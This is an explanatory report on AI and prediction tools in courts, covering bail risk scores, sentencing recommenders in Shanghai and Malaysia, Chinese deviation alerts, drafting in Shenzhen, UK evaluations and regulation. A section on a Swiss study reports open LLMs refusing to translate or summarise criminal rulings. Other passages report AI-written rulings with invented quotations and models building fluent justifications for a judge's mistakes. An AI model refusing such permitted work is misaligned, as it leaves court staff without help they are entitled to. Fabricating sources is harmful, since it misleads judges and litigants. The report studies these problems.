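*Man and machine* describes a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult, details that seem to have been informative. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether they would misbehave. The sample is small, but the results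 suggest that whether a court should encourage overrides depends partly on what its judges notice.

*Man and machine* also cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found more benefit. Use of risk tools was associated with lower odds of imprisonment (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised result from Dane County deserves more weight, although it covers one tool in one county.

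### Suggestions from language models

Judges' responses to risk scores are a poor guide to how they would treat an LLM's suggestion, because an LLM can present its answer as a reasoned legal opinion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced judges and members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, marked LLMs' answers to the chamber's entrance exam. The examiners found "cardinal errors" in the judgments the LLMs wrote, but warned that such a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The examiners were looking for mistakes, so the study does not show how many a busy judge would miss.

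Working courts have started to take part in research on AI assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) involved judges, research attorneys and staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court can give a default judgment when one party does not respond. Reviewing it largely means checking the other party's papers, which is a different task from predicting how a contested case will end.

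To measure over-reliance directly, researchers would give judges the same cases with a right suggestion, a wrong one or none, assigned at random. They would need both kinds of suggestion to calculate the overall effect:

change in correct decisions = a × gain from right suggestions − (1 − a) × loss from wrong suggestions

Here a is the share of suggestions that are right. Suppose an LLM is right 80% of the time, and its right suggestions raise the share of correct decisions by five points while its wrong ones lower it by 15. The overall gain is one point (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15), despite the 15-point loss in cases where the suggestion is wrong. An experiment that used only correct suggestions would miss that loss.

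A judge might not be able to spot an unreliable answer by reading the LLM's reasoning. When the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested gave contradictory answers to the same legal question, an expert found no unsound analysis in the reasoning for either answer.

### What carries over to predicted judgments

Some of these findings probably apply to predicted judgments too. A court cannot infer a system's effect from its accuracy. A prediction such as "appeal dismissed, 87%" may influence a judge by making dismissal easier to defend, as well as by providing information. Judges could also accept predictions more readily for some groups than for others, as they did with bail recommendations in Kentucky.

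The high rate of overrides is less likely to carry over to systems that predict court judgments. Virginia's judges overrode the risk score partly because they cared about things it did not measure, such as a young defendant's lower culpability. A system trained on past judgments would already reflect judges' usual leniency towards the young, so judges would have less reason to override it. They might follow it more often, including in unusual cases where it is wrong.

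Showing judges a predicted judgment also makes its accuracy harder to measure, because a judge who follows the prediction makes it correct. Researchers can still check a risk score against what released defendants do, since a judge who follows the score doesn't cause them to commit crimes. If the PSA had been a forecast of the judge's decision, its accuracy would have been 69.9% when the judge didn't see it and 75.5% when the judge did, even though the forecast was no better. If developers then trained the next version on those decisions, its training data would partly reflect the earlier version's influence on judges. To measure accuracy without that influence, a court would have to hide the predictions from judges in a random sample of cases.

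## Prediction and AI tools in working courts

In most courts, judges never see a predicted judgment. Courts mainly use AI to find, shorten, translate and draft text. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) looks at practice in several countries and finds none where AI replaces human judges.

Descriptions of "AI in court" can mislead because they often group together tools that do different things. For example, *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) lists case-law search, document processing and decision predictions together as services of China's "smart courts".

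| Task | What the user receives | Where courts use it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Past judgments that resemble the case | China |
| Summarising and translating | A shorter or translated version of a document | England and Wales, Switzerland |
| Drafting | Reasons for a decision the judge has already made | Shenzhen, China |
| Outcome prediction | A suggested sentence | Shanghai, China; Sabah and Sarawak, Malaysia |
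| Deviation alerts | A warning that a draft ruling differs from earlier ones | China |

A deviation alert also involves a prediction, even if the judge sees only the warning. The program has to estimate what courts usually decide in such cases before it can flag a draft as unusual.

### Predicted sentences in Shanghai and Malaysia

The clearest example of judgment prediction in daily use is Shanghai's "206" system. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) studies it with data from the city's prosecution service. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the system finds similar cases and recommends a sentence. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.

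Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases handled with the system also took 23% less time. Neither result measures accuracy. Prosecutors may have used the system more in routine cases, where judges would have been more likely to accept their recommendations anyway. The system also assists judges, so some of the agreement may arise because it gave the judge and the prosecutor the same recommendation.

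The predictions also matter before trial. In China, 87% of criminal cases now go through a procedure in which defendants can get a lighter sentence by admitting guilt. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor may show the defendant a predicted range of, say, three to five years and offer the lower end in return for a guilty plea. If the range is too high, the defendant may accept a poor offer, and the court's sentence will then seem to confirm the prediction.

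The Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a sentencing tool in February 2020. It covered two offences, drug possession and rape, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* lists its inputs as employment status, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. JudiFair's researchers thought several of these should not affect a sentence. Judges do not have to follow the tool's recommendation.

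The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, found that judges followed the tool's recommendations in a third of cases, as BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reports. It also considered the training data, which covered only 2014 to 2019, rather limited. The low rate of agreement could mean that the tool was often wrong, or that judges had information about the defendants that the tool lacked. Appeal decisions don't settle which explanation is right, and few cases of any kind have been reported. In one, described in Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice*, the trial judge gave a longer sentence than the tool recommended and the appeal court then reduced it.

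In 2017 the French courts of appeal in Rennes and Douai tested commercial software that forecast case outcomes and compensation amounts. They stopped after concluding that it added nothing useful to the judges' work.

### Similar cases and deviation alerts in China

China's courts want similar cases to end in similar judgments. A judge can know only a limited number of cases, so *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on the computerisation of Chinese courts, recommends warning judges whose rulings deviate. By 2019, many local courts were developing systems that send judges similar cases, and some had tried to build an "abnormal judgment warning" (The Diplomat, 2019).

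*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) uses fieldwork and court documents to explain how these tools now work. Judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. If a draft differs from earlier rulings or from administrative guidelines, the system issues an alert, and some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the draft must justify it to the court's leadership.

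Some alerts in Chinese courts can increase supervision without predicting or comparing outcomes. In Yibin, each court chooses in advance which kinds of case the platform should flag. The warning goes to a higher court, where a person decides whether to step in, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

Independent researchers have evaluated some parts of this system. Xu (2025), in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, studied more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and found that the mandatory search had greatly widened the influence of past cases. Zuo, of the University of Texas at Austin, compared ways of assigning cases to judges and found that random assignment matched experienced judges to complex cases less well and slightly lowered performance. Machine-learning assignment did about as well as manual assignment.

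Neither study tests the alerts. Testing them would require knowing how many drafts the system flagged, how many of those the judges then changed, and whether independent judges preferred the original or the revised version. Researchers do not seem to have published such figures. An alert shows only that the draft and the estimate disagree, and the estimate may be wrong, particularly in rare cases, where prediction systems do badly.

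Official figures describe how much courts use the technology and how much work it saves. Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner* describes a 2022 report in which the Supreme People's Court said that AI had a role in every verdict and had cut judges' workload by more than a third. That role can be as small as finding a document. The court launched its own legal language model, Faxin, in late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025).

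### Drafted reasons in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's courts have gone furthest in using LLMs, though for writing rather than prediction. Liu and Li (2025) report in *How do judges use large language models?* that the judge usually makes an initial decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Judges told them the tool helped most with moderately complex cases, because they already had good templates for simple cases and the model was not good enough for very complex ones.

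The court reports that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The system now covers 85 procedures, and dozens more cities will adopt it. According to earlier figures from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), civil and commercial judges resolved 49 cases a month after the system was introduced, up from 33 a year before.

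These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. In the earlier figures, total resolutions rose by 31% and resolutions per judge by 48.5%. If both cover the same cases and months, the number of judges must have fallen by about 12%, so some of the increase per judge may come from fewer judges sharing the work. None of the figures measures the quality of the decisions.

Deciding first protects the judge from being led by the model's answer, but the model may then defend the judge's own mistake, a problem Liu and Li call "echoes of bias". Suppose a judge misreads the date on a notice and decides that a tenant missed a deadline. Writing out the reasons might have led the judge to recheck the notice, but a model told to justify the decision may build a fluent argument around the wrong date. Liu and Li raise this as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens. The experiments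 on split US appeals make it plausible, since the models produced sound-looking reasons for opposite results.

### The Nuffield review of UK tools

In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a UK review for the Nuffield Foundation, which funds social research, Sargeant (2026) identified 45 tools in or close to the justice system. Seven had a public evaluation, one had a trial under way, and 37 had neither. Of the 27 tools in live use, 22 had no public evaluation.

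No tool in the inventory is mainly for predicting judgments. The 12 tools for courts and tribunals are for tasks such as transcription, scheduling, anonymisation and legal research. The closest to prediction are tools that sort incoming claims, such as one a law firm uses for negligence cases. But the review mostly leaves out criminal justice, so it is weak evidence about risk scores for defendants.

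Developers may keep their results private, so a tool with no public evaluation may still have been tested. Not all of the seven published evaluations are independent. The government carried out three of them on tools it had developed itself, and a vendor commissioned another.

Only one of the 12 court tools has an evaluation, a survey about software that helps lawyers sort documents for disclosure. Among the practitioners who chose to respond, 85% said the software did not save costs and about 42% said it made disclosure less accurate.

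The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested a tool that summarises interview transcripts. Staff with access to the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript. Specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. That rate also matters for prediction research, because several systems tested on past judgments were given only LLM-written summaries. The Home Office had too few cases to check whether the errors affected some groups of applicants more than others.

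Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. In September 2025, a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm in a reported decision that they had used it. The judge had used it to summarise the parties' documents. Lord Justice Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, has described using Copilot to look for inconsistencies in draft judgments. The Scottish courts service does not use AI for judicial decisions and is not considering it.

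### How people judge a process that uses AI

Sargeant's review also covers an experiment in which Tomlinson and colleagues asked 1,186 people in the UK to read about a benefits appeal. Among those who read a version in which AI summarised the file for the judge, 21.7% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9% of those who read about the ordinary process.

A second experiment, with 1,242 people, was about AI summaries of the hearing. Agreement was 14.5% with AI and 23.3% without. The ordinary process scored much lower than in the first experiment, so the two sets of figures may not count the same answers. That makes the two drops hard to compare. In both experiments, the AI version did worse on every measure, including dignity and privacy.

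None of these people had a case of their own at stake. Someone who has waited a year for a hearing might accept a summary that brings the hearing forward, or might resent the summary more than a survey participant would. The result also did not hold in a survey of 2,246 Kenyans, in which Flanagan and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between decisions informed by a human law clerk's analysis and those informed by an AI clerk's.

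### AI-written errors in rulings

The best-documented failures in courts involve generated text. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings in which lawyers had found many errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix contained invented quotations. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in public schools named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

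Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both chambers released the drafts before the usual checks. Wingate issued a corrected order, and Neals adopted a written policy on AI.

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant alleged that a Nevada state judge had handed an entire ruling over to AI. The litigant argued that such a ruling was not a judge's act, so the immunity that normally protects judges from lawsuits should not apply. The federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument because issuing a decision in a pending case is a judicial act, however the judge produced it (Tom's Hardware, *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, August 2026). Navarro did not decide whether the state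 judge had used AI or whether the law would allow it.

These incidents provide no evidence about the accuracy of predicted judgments, whose errors are harder to check. Lawyers could look up the false quotations in the CorMedix opinion and show that they did not exist. If a system shows a judge "appeal dismissed, 87%", the judge has no source to check it against, and one wrong result would not show that the percentage was badly calibrated.

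### Refusals on criminal material

An LLM can also fail by refusing a task. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses models on its own computers to translate and summarise, but not to predict the outcomes of appeals, which researchers have studied heavily. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested five open models similar to the court's on 100 passages from its published criminal rulings. The researchers, one of whom works at the court, varied the task and the languages to make 5,200 requests and sent each one three times.

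| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates would be much lower across the court's ordinary work, because the researchers chose the most disturbing passages, 89 of the 100 concerning sexual offences or minors. But for staff who handle such cases every day, a 7% refusal rate would be a regular nuisance. The burden would also be uneven, as Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German.

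Refusals could also distort tests of prediction. If a model refused to predict some sexual-offence cases and the researchers scored only its answers, the score would be weak evidence of its accuracy on those cases.

### Which risks researchers have observed

Writers on court AI often warn that it could pressure judges to conform, make past decisions self-reinforcing, encourage parties to tailor their submissions to the software, and produce outcomes that nobody can explain. The evidence for these four risks varies widely in strength.

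Researchers have observed pressure to conform in Chinese courts. Luo quotes a provincial High Court that described a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person", and judges in Jiangsu who called their drafting platform "multiple-choice justice". Wu and Lin found in their fieldwork that prosecutors struggled to depart from a recommended sentence once they had seen it. Both accounts are qualitative and don't measure how many rulings this pressure changes.

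*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which law students who saw similar cases with harsher sentences gave significantly harsher sentences themselves. Seeing lighter sentences had no significant effect. If judges reacted the same way, a search tool would make sentences longer on average as well as more alike. But most of the students had no practical experience of sentencing, and judges may be harder to sway.

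Outside China, judges seem to face less pressure to follow AI recommendations. Malaysian judges rejected most of the recommendations they saw, and *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One likely reason is that judges in those systems can ignore the advice without answering to a superior.

Self-reinforcing precedent is so far a theoretical risk. Suppose, for example, that sentences for one kind of theft average ten months, with a standard deviation of three, and a system warns judges about any draft sentence more than two standard deviations from the average. A 15-month draft gets no warning, because the upper limit is 16. Then every judge starts looking at similar cases and moves their sentences halfway towards the average. The standard deviation falls to 1.5 months, and once the system updates its figures, the upper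 limit drops to 13. A 15-month draft now triggers a warning, although neither the law nor the crime has changed.

Xu's finding that mandatory search widened the influence of past cases supports one step of this argument. Nobody seems to have tracked sentences through successive versions of a system to see whether their range narrows. If it did, researchers would still have to separate the loop's effect from the systems' intended effect, because these systems are meant to reduce unjustified differences.

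There is even less evidence of strategic filing, where parties word their claims to suit the software. Luo reports complaints from litigants that keyword filters may reject complex or unusual claims at filing. Such rejections would give litigants a reason to reword their claims, but the complaints don't show that they do. Word choice affects LLMs in experiments, which suggests that the tactic could work.

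In Shanghai and Malaysia, a judge still gives the sentence and can give reasons for it, but the defence gets no explanation of the figure that an AI tool first gave the judge or prosecutor. Defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system and often do not know that the prosecutor is using it, so they cannot challenge its figure. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that the lawyer Hamid Ismail was taken aback when a court in Sabah, Malaysia, used the sentencing tool on a client.

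Wu and Lin suggest two remedies: judges should form a view before they consult the system, and the defence should have access to it. Shenzhen's judges already decide first when they use the drafting tool. Defence access would help with plea bargaining, where a judge's independent view comes too late.

### Rules that require evidence

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring proof that a court's system works. The Act classes a system as high-risk if a judicial authority will use it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. This category would include a tool that predicts judgments for a judge, and probably many search tools. It does not include purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments, or forecasts that a law firm buys for its own clients.

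Providers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and state that level and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The Act does not set a minimum score or prescribe a measure, so a provider could report an accuracy no better than the majority baseline. A court would have to ask for that baseline, the errors on each outcome and a test on material from before the judgment.

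Since March 2019, French law has banned the reuse of judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they decide, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The law does not require evidence of accuracy or fairness, and people may still predict outcomes from the facts of a case. But it rules out experiments like those that added a judge's identity to a model, at least with named French judges. It also makes one kind of unfairness harder to find, because researchers cannot check whether an applicant's chances depend on which judge hears the case.

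In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India adopted a policy that forbids its district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. The courts must check the output of permitted tools and record each use. These records could help an outsider investigate an error, but the policy does not require measured error rates before a court starts using a tool.

Sargeant recommends that the UK make evaluation a condition of deployment where possible, and that evaluators measure what happens to the people whose cases pass through the system. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) propose a secure test environment for American courts, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the strongest models. A court could also use it to test forecasts on pending cases.
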